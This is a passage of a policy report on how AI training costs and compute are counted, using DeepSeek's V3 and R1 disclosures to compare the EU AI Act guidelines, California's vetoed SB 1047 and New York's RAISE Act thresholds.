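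Shared base models cause the same difficulty within the final runs. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built the reasoning model o1 on top of GPT-4o, and that this took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training GPT-4o. An estimate of o1's cost alone could reasonably include all of GPT-4o's training, since o1 could not exist without it. But adding that estimate to the cost of GPT-4o would count GPT-4o's training twice. When a company had released both a base model and a model built from it, Denain and Wu counted the base model's training only once.

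## DeepSeek-R1: whether earlier models and discarded work count

Developers rarely build a model from scratch. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 started from V3's base model, and an earlier R1-series model had helped to train V3. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a cost of $294,000 for R1, about a nineteenth of what it had reported for V3. That figure is believable for the stages it covers, but they are a small part of the work behind R1.

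### What the $294,000 covers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the cost in the supplement to their Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek's revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks the cost down by stage.

| Stage | Chips and time | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 512 chips for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
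| Creating data for fine-tuning | not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 512 chips for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek's first attempt was R1-Zero, which it made by training V3's base model only with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model. It first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

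Press accounts often paired the $294,000 with 512 chips running for 80 hours, but that covers only the last stage, which comes to 40,960 GPU-hours, or about $82,000. Most of the money went on R1-Zero, which used the same number of chips for almost two and a half times as long. The 80 hours is approximate, since DeepSeek also said that the last stage took about four days.

None of these stages includes training V3's base model. V3's pre-training and context extension cost $5.566 million at the same rental price, so the computing for R1, including its base model, cost about $5.86 million, twenty times the headline figure.

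The table also leaves out some work specific to R1. DeepSeek first tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips, but didn't report the hours. The table has no line for the people who checked the model's written reasoning, or for the reward models that scored answers for helpfulness and safety. It is unclear whether the last stage includes fine-tuning on the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek collected, but this matters little because the fine-tuning would have taken only about 2,000 GPU-hours at the speed of V3's pre-training.

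DeepSeek's cost total for R1 was in one respect more inclusive than its total for V3. It included the cost of creating data and of training R1-Zero, a separate model whose weights R1 did not inherit. According to Epoch AI, some of R1's first training examples were cleaned-up outputs from R1-Zero. The total for V3 has no entry for the model that wrote some of V3's training examples.

### Why Epoch AI's estimate was higher

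The $1 million that Epoch AI had estimated for R1, before DeepSeek published a cost, is more than three times the disclosed figure. Epoch started from the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero:

Training FLOP = answers generated × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8

Of the 8 FLOP, 4 are for generating each token and 4 for learning from it. Epoch read about 8,000 training steps off DeepSeek's charts and assumed that the average answer was 4,000 tokens long. It had to take the number of answers per step from DeepSeek's older work, which used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. Epoch called this figure the largest source of uncertainty in its calculation.

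The revised paper supplies the missing numbers. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question.

| | Epoch AI's assumption | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Cost of R1-Zero's training | about $1 million | $202,000 |

Epoch had assumed about a hundred times too many answers but overestimated the cost only fivefold, so the chips must have run much less efficiently than it thought. It had assumed about 23% utilisation, the same as in V3's pre-training. The disclosed GPU-hours imply roughly 1% if the 5.3 million answers averaged 4,000 tokens, or about 3% if they averaged 10,000. Epoch had considered even 5% unrealistically low. On this evidence, the lower range in Denain and Wu's appendix, 1% to 10%, looks more accurate than the range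 in their main text.

This low utilisation matters to the choice between a cost threshold and a compute threshold. R1-Zero took 3.6% as many GPU-hours as V3's final run, but only about 0.2% to 0.5% as much arithmetic as V3's pre-training. Relative to V3, reinforcement learning is therefore roughly ten times as large when measured in dollars as when measured in operations.

### The teacher missing from V3's total

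Casper and colleagues objected that V3's $5.576 million total leaves out the cost of a model V3 learned from. During post-training, DeepSeek had an R1-series model write examples of reasoning and trained V3 on them. This distillation gave V3 some of its teacher's ability, but the only post-training compute in the total is the 5,000 GPU-hours used to train V3 itself.

The objection is right in principle. If a developer can leave out the teacher model's cost, it can do the expensive part of the work on that model without reporting it. In V3's case, the missing amount is probably modest. DeepSeek has not published the cost of the internal version of R1 that taught V3, so the cost of R1 itself has to serve as an estimate.

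| What is added to V3's $5.576 million | Amount | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| R1's disclosed stages | $0.29 million | 5% |
| Epoch AI's earlier estimate for R1 | $1 million | 18% |
| R1's stages multiplied by MiniMax's ratio of research to final runs (4.4) | $1.3 million | 23% |
| R1's stages multiplied by OpenAI's ratio (10.4) | $3.1 million | 55% |

The last two rows include estimates for R1's experiments, based on the company-wide ratios calculated from Denain and Wu's work. A method as new as R1's may have needed more trial and error than an average model. But the experiments would have doubled V3's cost only if they had cost about eighteen times as much as everything DeepSeek disclosed for R1, and there is no evidence that they did.

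Including the teacher's cost also risks counting the same work twice. The released R1 was built on V3's base model, so adding R1's full $5.86 million to V3's $5.576 million gives $11.4 million but counts V3's pre-training twice. Counting each GPU-hour once gives $5.87 million for the two models together. If the teacher was built on an older base model instead, that model's pre-training would add to the total.

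The dependence also ran in the other direction. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using the finished V3 to judge some of R1's answers, and R1's fine-tuning reused part of V3's data. Suppose a rule said that each model's cost must include the full cost of any model that helped to train it. With V for V3's cost and R for R1's, in millions of dollars:

V = 5.576 + R

R = 0.294 + V

No pair of numbers satisfies both equations. A workable rule has to count each run once rather than add up the totals of whole models.

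### Three sets of rules

Casper and colleagues proposed seven principles for counting cost and compute. The principles are meant to make gaming harder, avoid discouraging developers from reducing risks, and let different companies and jurisdictions count in the same way. They count teacher models, synthetic data and the research that went into a model, but exclude work on safety.

The other two rulebooks count operations rather than money, but they also have to decide which work to include. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published its *Issue Brief* in 2024. Its members would be subject to any rule that a regulator adopted from the brief. The brief counts a piece of work only if information from it is explicitly part of the final model, so it excludes any version or branch that the developer discards.

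The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks, among other duties. The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training without fully defining it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, explain what to count. The annex starts with a broad rule that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions (European Commission, 2025).

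| Kind of work | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Training a teacher model | Not mentioned | No |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Yes, unless the data are public |
| Experiments and discarded branches | No | No, if they only teach the developer's staff something |
| Weights taken from an existing model | Yes, if the developer combines several models and trains the result | Yes |
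| Safety work | Separately trained safety filters do not count | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) do not count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | No |
| Tolerance for estimates | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | An error of up to 30% |

When a provider trains a student model by distillation, the Commission counts the computing the teacher model uses to generate private training data, but not the computing used to train the teacher. This includes samples the provider discards, so if the teacher writes 100 answers and the provider keeps the best 10, it must count the computing for all 100. The provider does not have to count an entire data-generation experiment that fails and whose results it discards.

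These guidelines contain no general exemption for safety work. A provider can leave red-teaming out of its count because it doesn't make the model more capable. But training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its parameters, and the Commission wants all computing that changes parameters to count. Casper and colleagues' concern about discouraging safety work therefore still applies to such training, although it usually takes little computing.

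The European Commission changed its approach to research while it was writing the guidelines. Its consultation draft of April 2025, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), excluded research, prototypes and small test runs because they took place before the main pre-training run. The final version instead uses a test based on how the computing contributed, and excludes work that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans". This is an improvement, because a developer can run experiments at any stage. The draft did not mention training teacher models, and it allowed only a 5% error, as the Forum's brief does.

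*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, had recommended counting by default everything that directly updates a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. The researchers wanted the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. For that purpose, ranking models consistently matters more than counting all their compute.

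The guidelines do not bind the courts, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

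### V3 and R1 under each set of rules

The table below applies each approach to V3. For comparison, it converts the computing each approach would include into dollars at $2 per GPU-hour, although the Forum and the Commission set no rule about money. The cost of experiments is Lambert's estimate. The cost of generating V3's examples is a guess based on the 5,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for creating R1's data.

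| Part of V3's development | Approximate cost | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $5.576 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experiments | $11–22 million | Yes | No | No |
| Training the teacher | $0.3 million or more | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Generating examples with the teacher | about $10,000 | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Total | | about $17–28 million | about $5.6 million | about $5.6 million |

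The earlier research experiments, which DeepSeek openly said it excluded, account for nearly all of the difference in V3's total. Casper and colleagues' objection about the teacher model is more striking but changes the total far less.

The same choice could decide V3's legal status in the EU. V3's final run used about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, and the model is comfortably exempt under the Commission's rules. If the experiments took two to four times as much computing as the final run, as Lambert thought, counting them would bring the total to between 1.0 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, at or above the threshold. The true total would probably be somewhat lower, since experiments usually do less arithmetic per GPU-hour, but it could still be close to the threshold.

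The Commission's guidelines give the formula 6 × total parameters × training tokens only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so it does not apply to V3. Using it for V3, which has 671 billion total parameters, would have an even larger effect, giving 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

For R1, the Commission's approach almost reverses DeepSeek's own accounts. R1 started from V3's weights, so the computing behind V3's base has to count. R1-Zero supplied examples but no weights, so the Commission could well treat it as a teacher and leave out its training. In GPU-hours, that would give:

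| Part of R1's development | DeepSeek's table | Under the Commission's rules |
|---|---|---|
| V3's base model | left out | 2,783,000 |
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | left out |
| Creating data | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | 41,000 |
| Total GPU-hours | 147,000 | 2,829,000 |
| At $2 an hour | $294,000 | about $5.66 million |

Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things. DeepSeek's total is what a company that already has V3's base model would pay to repeat the listed stages. The Commission wants to know how much computing went into the model's capabilities, regardless of who paid for it or when it was done.

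The gap is wider still when the base model belongs to someone else. DeepSeek also used R1's 800,000 examples to fine-tune six open models from Alibaba and Meta, the largest of which was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Training that model on two or three passes through the examples would take about 3,000 to 4,600 GPU-hours, or less than $10,000 at $2 an hour. According to Epoch AI, the Llama 3 models of this size took about twice as much training compute as V3, so the inherited compute is more than a thousand times what DeepSeek added. A regulatory trigger based on DeepSeek's own spending would count only the cost of fine-tuning, while one based on cumulative compute would count about twice V3's training compute.

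### How developers could exploit narrow rules

Developers can use each exclusion to leave work out of the total, and the teacher exclusion is the most useful for this. Suppose a company trains a very large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and never releases it. It then uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model on private data generated by the large one, and generating that data took 1 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, although the company used eleven times as much computing to make it.

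The large model used as the teacher may still be subject to the AI Act. The draft guidelines quote a recital of the Act that exempts models a company uses only internally, unless they are essential to a product or service for others. A company that sells a distilled model arguably depends on the teacher in that way. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the rules. Even so, the duties would apply to the teacher rather than to the distilled model the public uses.

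If the company in the same example published the data that the teacher generated, the student's total would fall to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because the compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count. The Commission excludes it because developers collect much of their data from the web and often can't tell which of it a model generated. But a developer always knows which data it generated itself, so the Commission could have limited the exclusion to data generated by others.

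The tolerance for errors offers a smaller opportunity to stay below the threshold. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, slightly more than the threshold. Providers have to document their assumptions, which the Commission can check. A dishonest provider would gain more by describing part of a run as exploratory research. That works only if it abandons the weights, because the computing used to produce any weights it reuses counts toward the total.

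These exclusions will matter more as training methods change. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of total training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training for reasoning. For V4, DeepSeek used more than ten specialist models as teachers. The Commission's guidelines would exclude the training of any teacher whose weights did not go into the final model.

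### What broader rules would cost

Broad counting closes these gaps but would require considerable record-keeping. Lambert's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to develop the post-training for one release. A developer would have to log each such run and decide which released model it belonged to. Some of the information may not exist. The Commission's draft noted that a company that buys synthetic data may not know how many samples the seller generated and rejected, and it proposed accepting reasonable estimates.

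Developers would also have to reveal more. The ratio of experiments to final runs shows how a company does research, and a list of teacher models could reveal some that it has not announced. Erben and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was the only company with a reasoning model that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its computing power. A law can limit public disclosure by having developers report to a regulator instead, and the AI Act requires the Commission to keep such information confidential. Companies may still worry about leaks, and outside researchers could not check the numbers.

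Timing is another difficulty. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Under the draft, providers would estimate their pre-training compute before the run begins, which they can do because they have to reserve the chips in advance. Experiments are much harder to forecast, and a developer might not know which ones contributed to the model until after the final run, when the law's early duties would already be overdue.

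The hardest problem is deciding how far back to count costs. V3 used a memory-compression method from V2, R1 used V3's base, and V3 learned from an R1-series model. A rule that followed every link would count most of the company's past spending toward a new model. A cut-off date would prevent this, but it would favor companies that finished their research early. A rule could instead include only runs that produced weights or data for the final model. That would include teacher models but exclude most experiments, and with them most of the money spent on V3.

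A legislature worried mainly about distillation can leave these questions open. It can keep a narrow measure of cost and add a separate provision for models trained on the outputs of a covered model, as New York's did in the RAISE Act.

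## California's SB 1047: $100 million at market prices

In August 2024, four months before DeepSeek published its figure for V3, California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which priced training in much the same way. The bill would have covered an AI model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so no court or agency had to interpret the definition.

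Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

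### The tests

The bill called the models it applied to "covered models" and had separate tests for new models and fine-tuned ones.

| | New model | Fine-tuned version of a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | more than 10^26 | at least 3 × 10^25 |
| Cost of that computing | more than $100 million | more than $10 million |
| Price to use | average market price of cloud computing at the start of training | the same, at the start of fine-tuning |
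| Who works it out | the developer, "reasonably" | the developer, "reasonably" |

A model had to meet both the compute and dollar tests. From 2026, the dollar amounts would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the two compute thresholds every year, but only the legislature could otherwise have changed the dollar amounts.

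The $10 million test would rarely have mattered. At the efficiency of V3's pre-training, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 24 million GPU-hours, or $49 million at $2 an hour. The rental price would have had to fall below about 41 cents an hour for the dollar test to exempt anyone the compute test did not.

The same $10 million figure also appears in the definition of a "covered model derivative", a copy or modified version for which the original developer kept some responsibility. Under the literal wording, a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Cheaper fine-tuning would have produced neither a derivative nor a new covered model, unless someone also combined the copy with other software. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply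 as a copy or modified version. The mistake could have mattered because cheap fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, cited OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples are enough to start changing a model's behavior.

### Why the bill gained a dollar test

The March 2024 version of the bill had no dollar test. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform about as well on common benchmarks. By 5 June, amendments had removed the benchmark clause and added the $100 million test.

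Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, had announced the new test at a public meeting. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report on the meeting. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, a sponsor of the bill, said there that the definition was aimed at a very small number of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

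Wiener gave the same reason in a July letter to two of the bill's main critics, the startup investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he wrote that a developer now had to "spend at least $100 million training an AI model" before it had any duties under the bill. This was imprecise because the bill counted the market price of the computing, regardless of what the developer spent.

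Andreessen Horowitz replied to Wiener in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), calling the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" and arguing that even young AI startups routinely had higher training costs. As evidence, it cited the many startups that had raised more than $100 million from investors to pay for training. But that money also has to pay for experiments, staff and later models, while the bill counted only the computing used to train one model.

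The firm also cited at least three existing models that had taken more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a sign that the bill would soon reach many startups. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. One of the three, Llama 3.1 405B, took less than 4 × 10^25 operations, and the GPU-hours Meta reported for it would have cost around $62 million at $2 each, so it would have fallen below both the compute and cost thresholds for a new model.

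Andreessen Horowitz was right, though, that the fine-tuning rule had no dollar threshold at the time. Wiener added the $10 million threshold two weeks later. Writing on behalf of another sponsor, Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the change was meant to protect developers who build on open models. A developer would have had duties only if its own fine-tuning reached the threshold, regardless of how much fine-tuning others had already done.

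Other opponents objected to combining the tests. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) predicted that the combination would create confusion and conflict between developers and the regulator. This was plausible given how much the bill left undefined.

### What the $100 million included

SB 1047 measured the cost of renting the computing power used in the final training run. The price applied to a "quantity of computing power", so staff, data and the purchase of chips did not count. A company that owned its chips would have had to price them as if it had rented them. Two developers that used the same chips for the same number of hours would have reached about the same figure, regardless of what each had paid for its hardware or whether it depreciated the chips over four years or six.

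The final bill also based penalties on the market price of the computing used in training. It kept the percentages from the March version, which, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, would have let the state recover up to 10% of the "cost, excluding labor, to develop" the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a run priced at $162 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $16 million. If the developer's total research computing had cost 4.4 times as much as the run, as MiniMax's did, the earlier wording could have allowed a first penalty of about $71 million, but the state would first have had to prove which research belonged to that model.

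The bill never defined training, so it is less clear whether experiments and discarded runs counted. The bill's phrase "trained using" a quantity of computing power most naturally refers to the computing that adjusted the model's own weights, which would have left out experiments, abandoned models and teacher models. The timing rules support this reading, because developers had to use the price at the start of training and meet their first duties before training began, whereas most experiments happen earlier and at other prices.

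A court could still have taken a broader view, since the bill's provisions were to be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The case for including discarded work is strongest when a run goes wrong and restarts from an earlier saved version, as V4's did, because the developer is training the same model throughout.

Whether experiments count could have decided if a developer had any duties under the bill. At V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour, a final run of 6 × 10^25 operations costs $97 million, which is below both thresholds. If the experiments took twice as much computing as the run, counting them would bring the total to 1.8 × 10^26 operations and $292 million, above both thresholds.

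The bill was also unclear about whether a developer's own post-training counted as fine-tuning. Suppose pre-training takes 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes another 4 × 10^25, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold. If the reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning, the pre-trained model falls below the threshold and is not a covered model. The fine-tuning test applies only to covered models, so the developer would have no duties under the bill.

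### What 10^26 operations cost

V3's pre-training averaged about 1.23 × 10^18 operations per GPU-hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 81 million GPU-hours and cost $162 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The cost would be below $100 million if the price were under about $1.23 per GPU-hour.

Rental prices in late 2026 were well above that. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions with specialist cloud providers, and at $3.53 as the median of 36 advertised prices. SB 1047 used the phrase "average market prices" without specifying transaction or advertised prices, so a developer could have defended either figure.

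| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Size a new model had to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | $286 million | 3.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | $222 million | 4.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $162 million | 6.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $1.23 | $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $81 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
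| $0.50 | $41 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

The bill's use of rental prices matters as much as how high those prices are. If the bill had used amortized cost, which averages about half the rental figure, the $162 million run would have counted as about $81 million and been exempt.

Of two developers using the same number of operations, the less efficient one was also more likely to have duties under the bill, because its training would cost more. V3's chips ran at about 35% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. A developer that managed only 15% would need 187 million GPU-hours for the same 10^26 operations, at a cost of $375 million. Its model would have stayed above $100 million until the price of a GPU-hour fell to about 53 cents.

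### The effect of requiring both tests

When computing gets cheaper, a developer can train the same model for less. Under SB 1047, a fall in prices could have exempted a model by bringing its training cost below $100 million, even though the model was no less dangerous.

Newer chips would bring the cost of a run of 10^26 operations much closer to $100 million than H100 prices suggest. Suppose a newer chip does twice as much arithmetic as an H100 for each dollar of rent, and its rent rises and falls with the H100's. At the H100 contract price of March 2026, $2.35 an hour, the run would cost $95 million on the newer chips. At October's transaction price, it would cost $111 million. The bill would therefore have exempted a developer that started the run in March but not one that started it in October. Part of the difference may arise because the two prices come from different indices, but a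 developer would have had the same choice of indices.

Over a longer period, the exemption would probably have grown. If rents fell by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, Epoch AI's estimate of chip progress, the $162 million run would cost less than $100 million after about 15 months. After that, the compute of the smallest run covered by the bill would grow by almost half each year, and slightly faster with the inflation adjustment. Rents can also rise for a while, as they did in 2026.

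The agency could not have fixed this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognised that the legislature might have to step in if a run of 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous. The committee also thought that models trained with only 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause critical harm, and it gave the agency the power to change the compute threshold partly for that reason. But 10^25 operations cost only about $16 million at V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour. The dollar test would have kept those models exempt however far the agency lowered the compute threshold, unless a GPU-hour cost more than $12.

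The law would still have covered the largest models by a wide margin. Grok 4's training took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which would cost more than $100 million at any price above 41 cents per hour. The dollar test would mainly have exempted developers slightly behind the leaders. That is defensible if dangerous abilities appear first in the most expensive models, where testing would find them, but less so if the cheaper models that follow have weaker safeguards.

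### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) treated the choice of threshold as central to the debate. He asked whether the law should be based on the cost and computing needed to develop a model, or on the system's actual risks "regardless of these factors". He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems.

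DeepSeek-V3 gave the first objection some support. It came out three months after the veto and performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its final training run used about a thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold and cost about an eighteenth of its dollar threshold. This shows how quickly capable models can become cheap, but not that the bill would have missed a dangerous one, since neither model is known to have been able to cause a critical harm.

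Wiener defended the cost test as a way to spare small developers. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports his argument that the $100 million and $10 million limits would exempt most smaller startups. The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Global Tech, also interpreted the dollar threshold as a way to exclude small companies' models.

Newsom also overstated the contrast between cost and risk. The bill used cost and compute to decide which developers had to assess their models, and those assessments covered the risk of specific harms. A law based on actual risk from the start would need another way to decide whose models to test, or it would have to test everyone's, including startups'. Newsom did not propose another method in the message.

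The benchmark clause in the March version would have partly met his objection, because it could have covered a small model that performed as well as a very large one. Wiener dropped it in the same amendments that added the $100 million test. Those amendments addressed the complaint that the bill would burden startups, but made it easier to criticize the bill for considering only size and cost. SB 53, which California passed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the training-cost test with one based on the developer's revenue.

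## New York's RAISE Act: total compute spending, later dropped

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Its sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, kept SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million for a single model. They added a test for a developer's total spending on such models and another for models distilled from them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten law has no test based on training cost.

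Under the June text, a "large developer" had to publish a safety protocol before releasing a frontier model and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people through a weapon or a crime the model committed autonomously. Most of these duties began at release, whereas SB 1047's began before training, so a developer could count the GPU-hours it had used instead of forecasting them.

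### What counted as compute cost

The version of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that both houses passed defined compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run". It required developers to reasonably assess that cost using the "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" at the start of training.

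The bill therefore counted only the cost of the final training run, and its history confirms that this was deliberate. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it in March, referred more loosely to compute used in "training a model", but the legislature had narrowed the phrase by June. Experiments and abandoned models did not count toward the cost, whereas SB 1047 had left open whether they did. As in California, a company that owned its chips had to price them as if it had rented them.

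The legislature also added the word "published", which favours advertised prices over the lower ones customers negotiate. At October 2026 prices and V3's efficiency, using advertised prices would have added about $64 million to the cost of 10^26 operations. The definition still didn't specify a chip type or contract length, so a developer could have chosen between an hourly rate and a cheaper long-term one.

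The act also did not define "final training run", so a developer could have argued that the run ended before post-training. The phrase appeared only in the definition of cost, so it was unclear whether the operations test was limited to the final run too. That test applied to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, much as SB 1047's did.

Suppose a final run takes 7 × 10^25 operations and costs $114 million, and the experiments take twice as many operations. The run meets the cost test by itself. It meets the operations test only if a court would count the experiments' operations, even though the act excluded their cost.

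### Adding up spending across models

The June text had two definitions of a frontier model and a separate test for the developer.

| Term | Test |
|---|---|
| Frontier model, main definition | more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million |
| Frontier model, by distillation | distilled from a model that meets the main definition, with a compute cost of its own above $5 million |
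| Large developer | has trained at least one frontier model and has spent more than $100 million in total compute costs on training frontier models |

The RAISE Act imposed duties only on large developers. In identifying them, it counted only the compute cost of final training runs for models that already qualified as frontier models. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) described large developers as companies that had spent over $100 million in computational resources to train advanced models, which sounds like a measure of a company's overall spending on AI.

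Any model that met the main definition had cost more than $100 million, so its developer passed the spending test with that model alone. The total could therefore make a difference only for a company whose frontier models were all distilled. The examples below assume that the teachers of the distilled models met the main definition. The first two rows use V3's efficiency and a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

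| A developer's models | Total cost of final runs | Large developer? |
|---|---|---|
| One model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations | $195 million | Yes |
| Three models of 8 × 10^25 operations | $390 million | No, because none is a frontier model |
| 25 distilled models at $4.9 million each | $122.5 million | No, because none costs more than $5 million |
| 17 distilled models at $5.576 million each | $94.8 million | No, because the total is too low |
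| 18 distilled models at $5.576 million each | $100.4 million | Yes |

The company in the second row spends twice as much as the one in the first but has no duties. To cover it, a law would have to count spending on all models, or at least on all models above a much lower limit.

The total had no time limit, so a company that kept distilling models would eventually have crossed $100 million, even if it took ten years. The act also did not adjust any of its dollar amounts for inflation, whereas SB 1047 would have. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the June text, pointed out that a model trained with 10^26 operations for $99 million would be exempt, and that cheaper hardware would make this easier to exploit. SB 1047 had the same weakness, but the RAISE Act gave no agency the power to update even the number of operations.

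The tests kept small companies out. Mowshowitz quotes an opponent from the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, who called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups", and replies that it would have affected none of them. That is probably right, since the bill would have covered a startup only if it had spent more than $100 million on qualifying final runs. In June 2025, Mowshowitz thought xAI's Grok 3 was likely the only existing model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

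### What a developer could leave out

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024, and the act's total for compute spending would have excluded the rest. OpenAI would still have been a large developer if GPT-4.5, whose final run cost around $390 million, took more than 10^26 operations.

The exclusions could have decided whether the law covered a company closer to the threshold. A failed run that the developer abandoned was not the final run, however expensive it was. If the developer resumed from an earlier saved version, it could also argue that the discarded part was never in the final run. Spending on staff and data did not count either.

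The purchase price of hardware also did not count toward compute costs under the act. For V3, only the rental value of the GPU-hours would have counted, whatever DeepSeek had paid for the chips. SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion estimate for the whole fleet would not have mattered. A company could have bought that many chips and used them only for experiments and serving customers without incurring any "compute costs" as the act defined them.

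The March version would have required large developers to report their total compute cost to the attorney general every year, along with an outside audit. The maximum fine would have been 5% of the reported total for a first violation and 15% for later ones, which would have given developers a reason to report a low number. The June text dropped the report and set the maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million. These equal the earlier percentages for a company that had spent $200 million, so the change lowered the maximum fines for companies that had spent more. Under the March version, a developer that had spent $490 million, the estimated cost of Grok 4, could have been fined up to $24.5 million for a first violation.

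### The $5 million distillation clause

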